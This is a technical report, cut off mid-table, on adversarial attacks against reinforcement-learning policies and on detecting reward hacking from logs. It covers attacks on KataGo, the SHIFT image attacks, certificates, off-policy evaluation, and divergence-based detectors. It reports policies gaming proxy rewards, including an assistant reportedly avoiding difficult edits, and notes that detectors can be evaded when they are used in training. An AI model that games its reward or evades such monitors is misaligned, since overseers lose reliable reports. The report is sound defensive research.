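Adversarial training can fail if the attacker is too strong. For example, if an agent has to cross a narrow bridge and the attacker hides the edges completely, no policy can get it across and the agent learns nothing. A weak attack avoids this problem but teaches the agent little in the rest of the task.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the attack's strength to the situation. The best return still possible under the attack must satisfy

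Q_attacked ≥ Q_strongest + α(Q_normal − Q_strongest)

where Q_normal is the best return without an attack and Q_strongest is the best return under the strongest allowed attack. With values of 100 and 20 and α = 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 68 within reach. A network estimates the return for different attack strengths, and the algorithm uses these estimates to limit the attack, with occasional stronger ones.

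On the cheetah task, α = 0.6 worked best. With or without an attack, the resulting policy did better than policies trained with fixed or randomly chosen attack strengths. Policies trained at one fixed strength were robust mainly at that strength. These results support adjusting the attack, but the experiments cover one task with three training runs per setting, and the main tests used a gradient attack that doesn't plan ahead.

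### Cheap filters in the RoAd-RL benchmark

Engineers can also filter the observations of a finished policy without retraining it. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested such filters on six policies, in a moon-landing task and a highway-driving task. Varying the attacks and filters gave 192 combinations. In the selection below, a score of 1 equals the return without an attack or filter, and each score combines several attack strengths.

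| Task, policy and attack | No filter | Average of last three observations | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing, DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | −2.018 |
| Moon landing, SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.634 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.170 |
| Highway, PPO, PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The detector replaces each suspicious observation with the last one it accepted. In the first three rows it did far more harm than the attack, probably because false alarms left the policy acting on old observations. Averaging almost halved the return of the SAC highway policy, which the attacks had barely affected, although Mohan and colleagues describe averaging as consistently strong.

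The highway policy trained with PPO scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and filter. It may take the same action whatever it observes, in which case the score isn't evidence of robustness. The attacks also targeted the policy without accounting for the filter, so an attacker who knew about the filter might do more harm. Engineers can at least check whether a filter itself does harm by running the policy with it when there is no attack.

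## Why adversarially trained policies can still be attacked

A policy's score under attack measures its performance against the attacks tried, and another attack may do more harm. Adversarial training doesn't cover undiscovered attacks or perturbations that exceed the assumed budget. It can also create new weaknesses while removing old ones. In a closed loop, even a brief attack can have lasting effects.

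### Retraining against a known opponent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked frozen policies for simulated robots that compete in pairs. In one game, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of games. An adversarial blocker, trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner, won 86%. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without touching it.

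The adversary won by giving the runner misleading observations. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner.

Training the runner further against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the first one had, by lying where the runner would trip over it. The retraining protected the runner only against the attack it had trained against, although the new adversary did need physical contact to win.

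### Ring-shaped groups in Go

Go players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits. With a few dozen visits per move, a recent version plays better than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although the adversary loses to amateurs. Its strategy, the cyclic attack, targets KataGo's stones when they form a closed ring, because KataGo often evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

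In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They chose Go because it looked like a favourable case for defence. The attacker can make only legal moves, the program is already far stronger than people, and a novice can easily learn to defend a ring of stones.

KataGo's developer had begun the first of these defences in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions with such rings. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the attacks, the network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search. The December 2023 network never lost to it. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that network, using 8% of the compute used for the defence. The adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, and its strategy hardly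 changed.

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo would give away two stones in a line of play that relied on recapturing one, although the rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. The network had the necessary information, because one of its inputs marks moves that this rule forbids. KataGo's developer added positions from both new attacks to the training data in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues produced another cyclic adversary through further training, and it won most of its games against the May 2024 network.

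### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Training on a few hand-written positions may have been too narrow, so Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo and an adversary in turn. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

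After nine rounds of adversarial training, the final KataGo network beat all the adversaries it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games against the final network at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train that network.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
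|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

At 4,096 visits, the fresh adversary won 4% of games against the defended network, whereas the original attack had won 97% against the undefended program. But this improvement depended on the attacker, as the last adversary of the nine rounds, which had much more training (26% of the defended network's compute), still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

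More search doesn't reliably correct a bad judgement, because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists positions in which the undefended KataGo missed the right move even after a billion visits.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from its convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board and might therefore misjudge a group that stretches across it. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits, but a retrained cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

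That leaves self-play as a likely cause. When a program trains against itself, its opponent has the same weakness and doesn't exploit the mistake. In adversarial training the opponent does exploit it, but only with the rings that come up during training. The rings in these attacks differed in size, location and the stones inside them. People find all of them about equally easy to handle, but KataGo seems to learn each kind more or less separately.

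Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in more open-ended tasks than in Go. This is plausible for a robot in a busy street but less clear for the office controller, because a Go opponent can steer the game over a hundred moves or more, while the intruder can only shift one reading by 0.2 degrees.

The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024. The KataGo project released version 1.16.0 in April 2025 and was still collecting training games from contributors in May 2025. There seems to be no published test of a freshly trained adversary against the later networks, so it is unknown whether those networks still have the weakness.

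### Realistic changes that the budget leaves out

A perturbation budget for images usually limits the change to each pixel. It allows faint noise over the whole image but forbids a large change to a few pixels, even if the result looks natural. In a driving scene, the faint noise leaves every pedestrian in place. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that recent defences look effective largely because the attacks used to test them could hardly change what an image shows.

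Their own attack, SHIFT, has no such limit. It uses a diffusion model to generate false images that look like ordinary scenes from the same environment, and steers it towards images that make the policy choose badly. One version, SHIFT-O, alters the current scene, for instance by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other, SHIFT-I, shows the policy a consistent but imaginary sequence of events, in which the car has passed the crossing when it is really still approaching. In the office, an attacker could do the equivalent by replaying a cool morning's readings on a hot afternoon. Each reading would look normal but could be several degrees wrong.

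Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT on several defences. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN make the policy less sensitive or more cautious, while DP-DQN and DMBP clean the observations with a diffusion model. CAR-DQN, another training method, aims to reduce the largest error in the value estimates instead of the average. In Freeway, the player scores by getting a chicken across a busy road. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN policy scored 34.1 in Freeway and 21.0 in Pong, where 21 is the maximum. Each table cell shows the score when SHIFT attacked every step, then the score when it attacked a quarter of the steps.

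| Policy | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | −21.0 / −20.8 | −21.0 / −21.0 | 1.2 / 19.6 | 12.2 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | −20.8 / −21.0 | 19.4 / 27.6 | 19.4 / 19.6 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 / −21.0 | −21.0 / −21.0 | 20.2 / 26.8 | 20.2 / 20.8 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −20.0 | −21.0 / −21.0 | 10.2 / 20.8 | 15.0 / 17.2 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −9.2 | −21.0 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 28.0 | 10.6 / 7.4 |
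| DMBP | −14.0 / −9.8 | −20.6 / −20.2 | 22.0 / 31.0 | 19.2 / 14.6 |

In Pong, almost every defence failed completely. In Freeway, the defences helped against SHIFT-O but much less against SHIFT-I, where DP-DQN did about as badly as the undefended policy. A model that checks each image against the previous ones has little to correct when the false images are consistent with each other.

Sun and colleagues say that SHIFT breaks all known defences and cuts returns by more than half in various environments. That overstates the Freeway results, in which SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN never fell below 57% of the ordinary policy's unattacked score. The comparison also lacks unattacked scores for the defended policies, so part of their shortfall may come from the defence rather than the attack.

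DP-DQN had looked strong against older attacks. A gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to 15 brightness levels reduced its Freeway score only to 29.0 and changed its action in 3.2% of steps, compared with 51.4% for SHIFT-I.

### A trade-off for the attacker

An ideal attack on a policy that takes images as input would change what the image means for the decision, be consistent with the images the policy has already received, and stay close to the true scene. Sun and colleagues argue that current attacks do at most two of these three things well.

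| Attack | Changes the meaning | Fits earlier observations | Stays close to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel noise | No | Yes | Yes |
| SHIFT-O | Yes | Imperfectly | Yes |
| SHIFT-I | Yes | Yes | No |

A defender could check for pedestrians who vanish between two frames, which is a sign of SHIFT-O, though this is difficult to detect automatically in a complex scene. SHIFT-I becomes detectable as soon as the policy receives a single true observation, for example from a second camera that the attacker doesn't control.

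The trade-off describes existing attacks and doesn't prove that a better one is impossible. The evidence for the middle column is also thin. Sun and colleagues measured how much the image changed from one step to the next. The averages for SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I were 0.89 and 0.84, a difference smaller than their run-to-run variation.

### Training can move the weak spots

Adversarial training may also make a policy more sensitive to some changes. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, looked for this effect in Atari policies trained with and without SA-DQN's smoothing penalty.

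For each policy, Korkmaz computed the smallest change to the image that would alter the preferred action, then split that change into spatial frequencies. High frequencies are fine detail, such as neighbouring pixels that alternate between brighter and darker. Low frequencies are gradual variations across large areas, such as a shadow over half the screen. In all three games tested, the changes that fooled the adversarially trained policies contained more low frequencies than those that fooled the policies trained without adversarial training.

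Korkmaz also set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded how much value the policy would lose by acting on the altered image. Dividing the sum of these losses by the square root of the sum of their squares shows how concentrated they are. If n pixels mattered equally and the others not at all, this ratio would be √n. With adversarial training, the ratio in Pong fell from 49.8 to 1.95, equivalent to a drop from about 2,500 equally important pixels to about 4, out of 7,056. In Freeway, the equivalent number fell from about 2,900 to about 420. The sensitive pixels were also in different places in some games, though in BankHeist the standard and adversarially trained policies were both sensitive around the fuel gauge.

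These results show a change in where the policies are sensitive, but they don't show that adversarial training made them less safe overall. The smallest effective change reveals a policy's weakest direction. An adversarially trained policy could be weakest at low frequencies and still resist low-frequency changes better than an ordinary policy. Korkmaz says only that such policies "may be more sensitive" to them. The frequency analysis covers three games and one defence, and it measures changed actions, which may not reduce the return.

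Gleave and colleagues give more direct evidence that defending a policy against an adversary can weaken it against other opponents. A runner they retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Even when they retrained the runner against both opponents, the normal blocker won 57% of games, up from 48% before the retraining.

### A brief attack can have lasting effects

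Because a policy's actions change the states that follow, an attack on a few steps can affect many later ones. The office intruder, for example, has to alter only about 4% of the readings to keep the second chiller running all afternoon. In a loop with a positive Lyapunov exponent, the gap between the attacked trajectory and the original one can keep growing after the attack has stopped.

SHIFT provides some evidence of this, but only SHIFT-O gives a fair test. When SHIFT-O attacks a quarter of the steps, the policy receives the true image at the rest. SHIFT-I keeps supplying imaginary images between its attacks, so the policy never goes back to seeing true ones.

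In Pong, SHIFT-O reduced the undefended policy's score from 21.0 to −20.8, almost the lowest possible, by attacking a quarter of the steps. In Freeway, attacking a quarter of the steps did 44% as much harm as attacking every step. The attacker chose the steps at which the best and worst actions differed most in value, so these results reflect the choice of steps as well as the attacks' lasting effects.

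Attacking only some of the steps can also do little harm. In the shooting game Doom, the undefended policy scored 75.4 without an attack. All six policies scored below −100 when SHIFT-O attacked every step, but five of the six scored between 55 and 65 when it attacked a quarter of the steps. Policies may have more opportunity to recover between attacks in Doom than in Pong, where missing the ball loses a point. As with the imitation-learning bounds, much of the harm depends on how easily the policy can undo a mistake.

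### What an attacker needs

Many of these results assume an attacker who knows a great deal about the policy.

| Result | Access that the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robot opponents | Unlimited practice against a frozen copy, but no weights |
| Attacks on KataGo | The network's output for any chosen position, but no weights |
| SHIFT | The policy and its value estimates, its defences, the true state at every step, and control of the images |
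| Frequency analysis | The policy itself, from which to compute the smallest effective change |

SHIFT requires the most of an attacker, who must read the true state and replace the camera feed in real time. Anyone who can do that has already broken into most of the system. SHIFT's diffusion model does not depend on the policy under attack, but guiding the model towards harmful images depends on that policy.

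Access to the target policy matters less once an attack is known. A human expert reproduced several of the attacks on the defended Go programs without running any adversary during the game. The original cyclic adversary also won a few games against the vision transformer, which shows that an attack can work against a system the attacker has never studied.

Gleave and colleagues point out that freezing a policy after testing, which is standard in safety-critical systems, lets an attacker practise against a policy that doesn't change. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defended program while an adversary is still learning to beat it. This would make the attacker's practice less useful, but it would also bring back the risks of learning after deployment.

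### Making attacks more expensive

Defenders can argue that a defence is worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every attack. The new Go adversary trained for the equivalent of about 1,400 days on one data-centre graphics processor before it stopped improving, and it still rarely won at 4,096 visits. An amateur attacker is unlikely to use that much computing to win at Go.

The percentages that Tseng and colleagues report make attacks seem to need less compute than they do, because they compare an attack's compute with all the compute that went into the defended network. Within the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to withstand them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, if somebody finds a way to generate varied attacks with less compute.

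However, a defender who relies on search needs extra computation at every move, while the attacker only has to train once. Going from 512 visits to 4,096 takes roughly eight times as much computation per move. A building controller that runs a network once every five minutes, with no search, can't use this defense unless engineers add a model of the building for it to plan with.

### What a certificate guarantees

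A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of harm. The proof holds whatever the attacker knows and also covers new attacks within that budget.

Some certificates cover single decisions. CROP, a 2022 method, averages the policy's value estimates over many noisy copies of an observation. These averages change gradually with the observation, so when the best action is well ahead of the second best, no small change to the observation can reverse their order. In the office, such a certificate could cover the decision about the second chiller at 22.0 degrees but not at 23.9, where an attacker has most to gain. Korkmaz found changes within an SA-DQN policy's supposedly certified budget that altered its preferred action. This is possible if the certificate covers only some states.

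Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify the return of a whole episode. The work dates from September 2026 and extends earlier certificates for average return to measures that also penalise variation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy uses it.
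2. Run many episodes without an attack and record the returns.
3. Calculate how much an attack with a total budget of ε can change the probabilities of what the policy observes.
4. Find the lowest return that a change of this size could cause, and subtract a margin for sampling error.

The result is a lower bound that holds with at least 99% confidence. The added noise makes this possible by partly hiding the attack. If the policy receives 22.2, the room may be at 22.2, or it may be at 22.0 with some noise added. When the budget limits the sum of all changes, the total-variation distance between what the policy observes with and without the attack is at most

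2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The average return can't fall by more than this fraction of the range between the worst and best possible returns. Suppose returns run from 0 to 100 and the noisy policy averages 90. An attack with ε = σ can then lower the average by at most 38, to 52. With ε = 2σ the bound is about 22, and with ε = 4σ it is zero. The margin for sampling error takes off another 1.6 points if the engineers run 10,000 episodes.

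Li and colleagues tested a moon-landing task, a pole-balancing task and the maintenance of a machine that wears out. For each task, the formula gives the largest possible loss at the noise levels they used, as a share of the range of returns.

| Budget ε | Moon landing, σ = 0.05 | Pole balancing, σ = 0.2 | Maintenance, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 20% | 8% |
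| 0.2 | 95% | 38% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 79% | 38% |
| 1 | 100% | 99% | 68% |

Li and colleagues computed bounds for attack budgets up to 1 in the moon-landing task, but this formula guarantees almost nothing above about 0.2. When the budget limits the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares), they use a different measure that can give a better bound. Adding more noise also strengthens the guarantee, but it makes the policy perform worse.

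The budget covers the whole episode, so it is much stricter than the per-step budgets in most attack research. If the office intruder changes all 288 readings in a day by 0.2 degrees, the total change is 57.6 degrees, and even the square root of the summed squares is 3.4 degrees. A useful certificate would need noise of about that size on every reading, and the policy could then hardly distinguish a comfortable room from a hot one.

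The argument also has a gap. Li and colleagues derive their threshold for an attack on the first observation only, on the grounds that an early error affects everything that follows. This doesn't rule out a later error doing more harm, and in the office a false reading at 23.9 degrees does far more harm than one at midnight. They also cite Kumar, Levine and Feizi, who proved in 2021, for a related certificate, that the worst attack can be rewritten as one that uses its whole budget on the first step. The guarantee against attacks later in the episode depends on that theorem also holding for Li and colleagues' certificate.

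Li and colleagues also found that training a policy to avoid risk usually raised its certified return, especially for larger budgets. In the maintenance task, repairing the machine early costs 2 and repairing it after it wears out costs 5. A cautious policy repairs the machine sooner, so a somewhat wrong reading of a badly worn machine is less likely to change its decision. A policy that is too cautious repairs a machine that is still in good condition, and its certified return falls.

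## What to log and how to judge a policy from its record

Tests and certificates cover the conditions that engineers thought of before release. After release, most of what engineers can learn about a policy comes from its log, which records the policy's inputs, its actions and what happened next. They have to choose what to log before they know what will go wrong.

### What each field is for

The table lists what the office controller should record every five minutes.

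| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Observation as the policy received it | Did the policy respond badly, or did it respond sensibly to a wrong reading? |
| Action taken, and the probability the policy gave it | How well would a different policy have done? |
| Policy version and reward version | Did the behaviour change, or only the formula that scores it? |
| Each component of the reward | Which part of the reward rose, and which part fell? |
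| Next observation | Does the building still respond to the same action in the same way? |
| Random seeds | Can engineers repeat a test under the same conditions? |
| Human overrides | Did the policy choose this action, or did a person? |
| Delayed outcome, measured independently of the reward | Did the policy achieve what its designers wanted? |

The log should include the exact numbers that entered the network, because rounding them could erase all trace of an attack as faint as those on the Atari policies. It should also include the action's probability, because recomputing it later from the saved weights may give a slightly different result if the numerical precision or hardware differs.

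Logging each reward component separately lets engineers recalculate past returns under a new reward. If the building's owner decides that temperature discomfort should count twice as much, the engineers can apply the new weight to last year's data. They can add humidity to the reward only if a meter was recording it, which is a good reason to store readings that neither the policy nor the reward uses. Storage is rarely an obstacle for a controller like this one, whose log grows by only about 105,000 rows a year.

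*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a false result caused by careless handling of seeds. The author gave every test the same seed so that several policies would face the same secret words in the game Wordle. However, one random generator chose both the secret words and the policies' guesses, so two policies that needed different numbers of guesses soon faced different words. In this comparison, one policy seemed to lower the true score by 0.051. The author then gave the secret words their own random sequence and repeated the training twice, which produced changes of −0.002 and +0.002.

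Overrides can mislead an analyst even when the log marks them. Suppose operators start the second chiller early when they see a thunderstorm coming. In the log, early starts will tend to come before uncomfortable afternoons, although the storms cause the discomfort. This is called confounding. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) corrects for it with an instrument, a recorded variable that influences the action but affects the outcome only through that action. In the office, the instrument could be a random prompt to consider the second chiller.

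### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some logging in the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the systems in use. Providers must also collect and analyse performance data under a written plan, according to the Commission's *Article 72* page. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act doesn't specify which data to record, and treats drift detection as one way to do this monitoring.

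*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed Article 12 of the AI Act to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. It did not postpone Article 72. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date, and Digital Policy Alert takes Article 72 to apply to some Annex I products from then. Article 72's monitoring duty may have little practical force yet, because providers have to monitor compliance with requirements that don't apply until later. The Commission's guidance and template for the monitoring plan are due by 2 September 2027.

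The office controller would probably fall outside these rules. According to the amending regulation, a system intended only to optimise performance or improve efficiency has no safety function.

### Estimating a new policy from an old log

Before engineers install a new controller, they can use off-policy evaluation to estimate how well it will do from data that another policy collected. The simplest method, importance weighting, gives more weight to logged episodes that the new policy would have been more likely than that other policy to produce.

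Let π_b be the policy that produced the log and π_e the one to evaluate. The probability of an episode is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability of the action and then of the next state. The building responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so when we divide the episode's probability under π_e by its probability under π_b, everything cancels except the actions:

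w = ∏ₜ π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

The estimate is the average of wG over the logged episodes, where G is the return. It doesn't require the transition probabilities, because the building's response cancels out of w.

Suppose that on hot afternoons the current policy starts the second chiller 10% of the time and the new policy would start it 50% of the time. An afternoon with a start gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and one without gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If afternoons with a start have an average return of −12 and the others −8, the current policy averages −8.4 and the estimate for the new one is

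0.1 × 5 × (−12) + 0.9 × 0.56 × (−8) ≈ −10

The method requires the old policy to give some probability to every action that the new one might take. A deterministic policy doesn't do this. If the current controller never starts the second chiller below 24 degrees, its log contains nothing about what would happen if it did. Engineers commonly switch off random exploration before deployment, so many logs can't support the method. Engineers can instead keep a little randomness where either action is safe, though this slightly reduces performance.

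### Why long episodes need so much data

The weights average 1 over many episodes, but a few may be very large while most are close to zero. The average squared weight measures this spread. It is about 2.8 in the chiller example, which has only one decision. It is 1.05 when the old policy chooses equally between two actions and the new policy splits them 61 to 39.

If the squared weight averages 1.05 at every step, whatever happened before, the averages multiply along the episode. Over 100 steps, their product is 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131, so engineers need roughly 131 times as many logged episodes as they would if they ran the new policy itself. Over the 288 steps of an office day, the factor is about 1.3 million, so they would need nearly 3,500 years of logs to match one day of running the new controller. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under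 some further assumptions, the variance must grow at least exponentially with the horizon.

Analysts keep track of this problem with the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

which is the number of equally weighted episodes that would be about as informative. With an average squared weight of 131, a log of 1,000 episodes has an effective sample size of about 8.

### Remedies and their biases

An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so analysts can multiply each reward by only the probability ratios up to that step. Early rewards then have much shorter products. The estimate is still correct on average, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that over a finite horizon it isn't guaranteed to be less noisy than an estimate that multiplies every reward by the ratios from all steps.

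Most other remedies reduce noise but add some bias. Self-normalised weighting divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. The bias shrinks as data accumulate, and the estimate always lies between the lowest and highest returns in the log. This can be misleading when there is little effective data, because if one episode has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that episode's return and may look reasonable.

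Clipping caps the weights, and its bias is more worrying for safety. Suppose the old policy starts the second chiller 1% of the time, the new one would do so 50% of the time, and each start costs 1. The new policy's true average cost is 0.5. Each start should have a weight of 50, but with a cap of 10 the estimated cost is only 0.01 × 10 × 1 = 0.1. Clipping therefore understates the harm from actions the old policy rarely took, which are often the ones engineers most need to check.

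Another approach replaces the long product with a comparison of how often the two policies visit each state. If the log comes from a policy that has settled into long-run visit frequencies p_∞(s), the weight of a state is

ω(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ pₜ(s) / p_∞(s)

where pₜ(s) is the probability that the new policy is in state s at step t. Only one further ratio, for the current action, is needed. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, estimate the new policy's visits one step at a time to avoid variance that grows exponentially with the horizon.

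These state weights have to be estimated, and the calculation treats the recorded observation as the complete state. The office log doesn't contain the temperature of the concrete, so two afternoons with the same readings would count as the same state even if the floors were much colder on one of them. The long product avoids this problem because the building's response cancels out, whether or not its causes were recorded.

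Engineers can also fit a model to the log and use it to calculate the new policy's return. This gives steady estimates, but any error in the model becomes an error in the estimate, and the simulation lemma shows how quickly these errors can add up. Doubly robust methods start from the model's prediction and correct it with importance weights. They are right on average if either the model or the logged probabilities are right, but the correction is still noisy when the weights are extreme.

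Companies use off-policy evaluation mainly to discard poor candidate policies before a live test. The Wordle post cites examples from the payments company Adyen and the advertising company Criteo, where live comparisons of recommender systems often took several weeks. Over long horizons, this kind of screening seems to be about as much as the method can support.

### Why reward hacking looks healthy on a reward chart

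Off-policy evaluation estimates whatever reward is logged. If the log contains only the proxy reward, even a perfectly accurate estimate will favour a policy that exploits the proxy. In the office example, the deployed policy has a higher proxy return than the better policy, so a chart of reward over time would have shown an improvement on the day the offices began to turn clammy. Training selects policies for a high proxy reward, so engineers should expect a high value on the chart from both a good policy and one that exploits the proxy.

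The separate components are somewhat more informative. In the office, energy use is 80 instead of 90 while temperature discomfort stays at 5. Neither number measures humidity, but a careful engineer would ask how the building used 11% less energy without getting any warmer, and would find that the chilled water was warmer than before. Simple counts of what a policy does can also help. A fall in the share of replies containing edits led Cursor to notice that Composer was avoiding difficult edits.

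Even a measure outside the reward can miss the damage if it is too coarse. One of the Wordle policies learned from a proxy that overvalued "yellow" letters, which are in the secret word but in the wrong place.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.390 | 0.527 |
| Share of games solved | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| True score, which also rewards speed | 0.245 | 0.207 |

Anyone who watched only the proxy and the share of games solved would have approved this policy. Whether it is worse depends on how much solving quickly matters. A player who cared only about solving the puzzle would prefer it. Its true score fell on 35% of the secret words and rose on about 36%.

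### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

A change in behaviour might reveal hacking when the reward can't. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark to test this, using policies of different sizes from their traffic and pandemic simulations. One author labelled each policy acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, and the team left out ambiguous cases. A detector had to separate the two groups without access to the true reward. For comparison, it received one trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network that performed acceptably but not optimally.

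Their detectors work as follows:

1. Run the unknown policy, 5 times in the traffic simulation or 32 times in the pandemic one.
2. At regular intervals, record the probabilities P that it gives to its possible actions.
3. Calculate the probabilities Q that the trusted policy would give to the actions in the same situation.
4. Measure the distance between P and Q.
5. Combine the distances from all the runs into one score, using either their mean or their range.

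One distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of P and Q from the midpoint between them. The other is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as

½ Σ (√P − √Q)²

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions. It runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for policies that never choose the same action. For controllers that start the second chiller 10% and 50% of the time, it is about 0.11.

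Pan and colleagues measure a detector's success by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 50%.

| Task and fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
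| Merge, speed measured over too small an area | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. In the pandemic task, the range did far better than the mean. This may be because the problematic policies differed from the trusted one mainly on the few days when they tightened restrictions early, and averaging over 200 days dilutes that difference.

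The numbers are also less precise than they look. Seven problematic and three acceptable policies make only 21 pairs, so an AUROC of 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 of them correctly. Changing the score of one acceptable policy could have moved the AUROC by up to 33 percentage points.

Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. All three detectors score 0.824 on the first merge task. A detector that flagged every policy would get the same score, because seven of the ten policies were problematic. The range detector also does no better than flagging every policy on the second merge task and the bottleneck task.

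Most updates to a deployed policy are presumably acceptable, which makes detection harder. Suppose a detector catches 80% of problematic updates and wrongly flags 20% of acceptable ones. If one update in a hundred is problematic, only about 4% of the detector's alarms will be correct.

More basically, distance from the trusted policy doesn't show whether the unknown policy is better or worse. The trusted policy is only acceptable, so a much better policy would also behave differently. The two are also compared in situations the unknown policy reached. The trusted policy may never have encountered some of these, so its choices there may be a poor guide.

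Even so, the method takes little work if the log includes the observations and the deployed policy's action probabilities. Engineers can feed the observations to a stored copy of the trusted policy, without giving it control of anything, and compare its action probabilities with the recorded ones. This shows where the two policies disagree most, so a person can review those cases. Pan and colleagues warn against using such a detector in the training objective unless it can withstand deliberate evasion, because training would otherwise favour policies that escape detection.

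### Can missing data reveal a hacking policy?

A policy that has found a new exploit will often do things the old policy almost never did. Importance weighting then breaks down because the log contains too few relevant episodes. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* asks whether this breakdown could itself serve as an alarm.

The author used a small language model that chose each guess from 156 words, so the exact probability of every action could be calculated. A well-behaved policy played 2,000 logged games with 15% random exploration. The author used this log to estimate the proxy rewards of other policies, then ran those policies to check the estimates. In the table, effective data is the effective sample size as a share of the 2,000 games. Rare guesses are the share of a policy's guesses that the logging policy would make only through random exploration,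 with a probability of about 0.001.

| Policy evaluated | Actual proxy | Estimated proxy | Effective data | Rare guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
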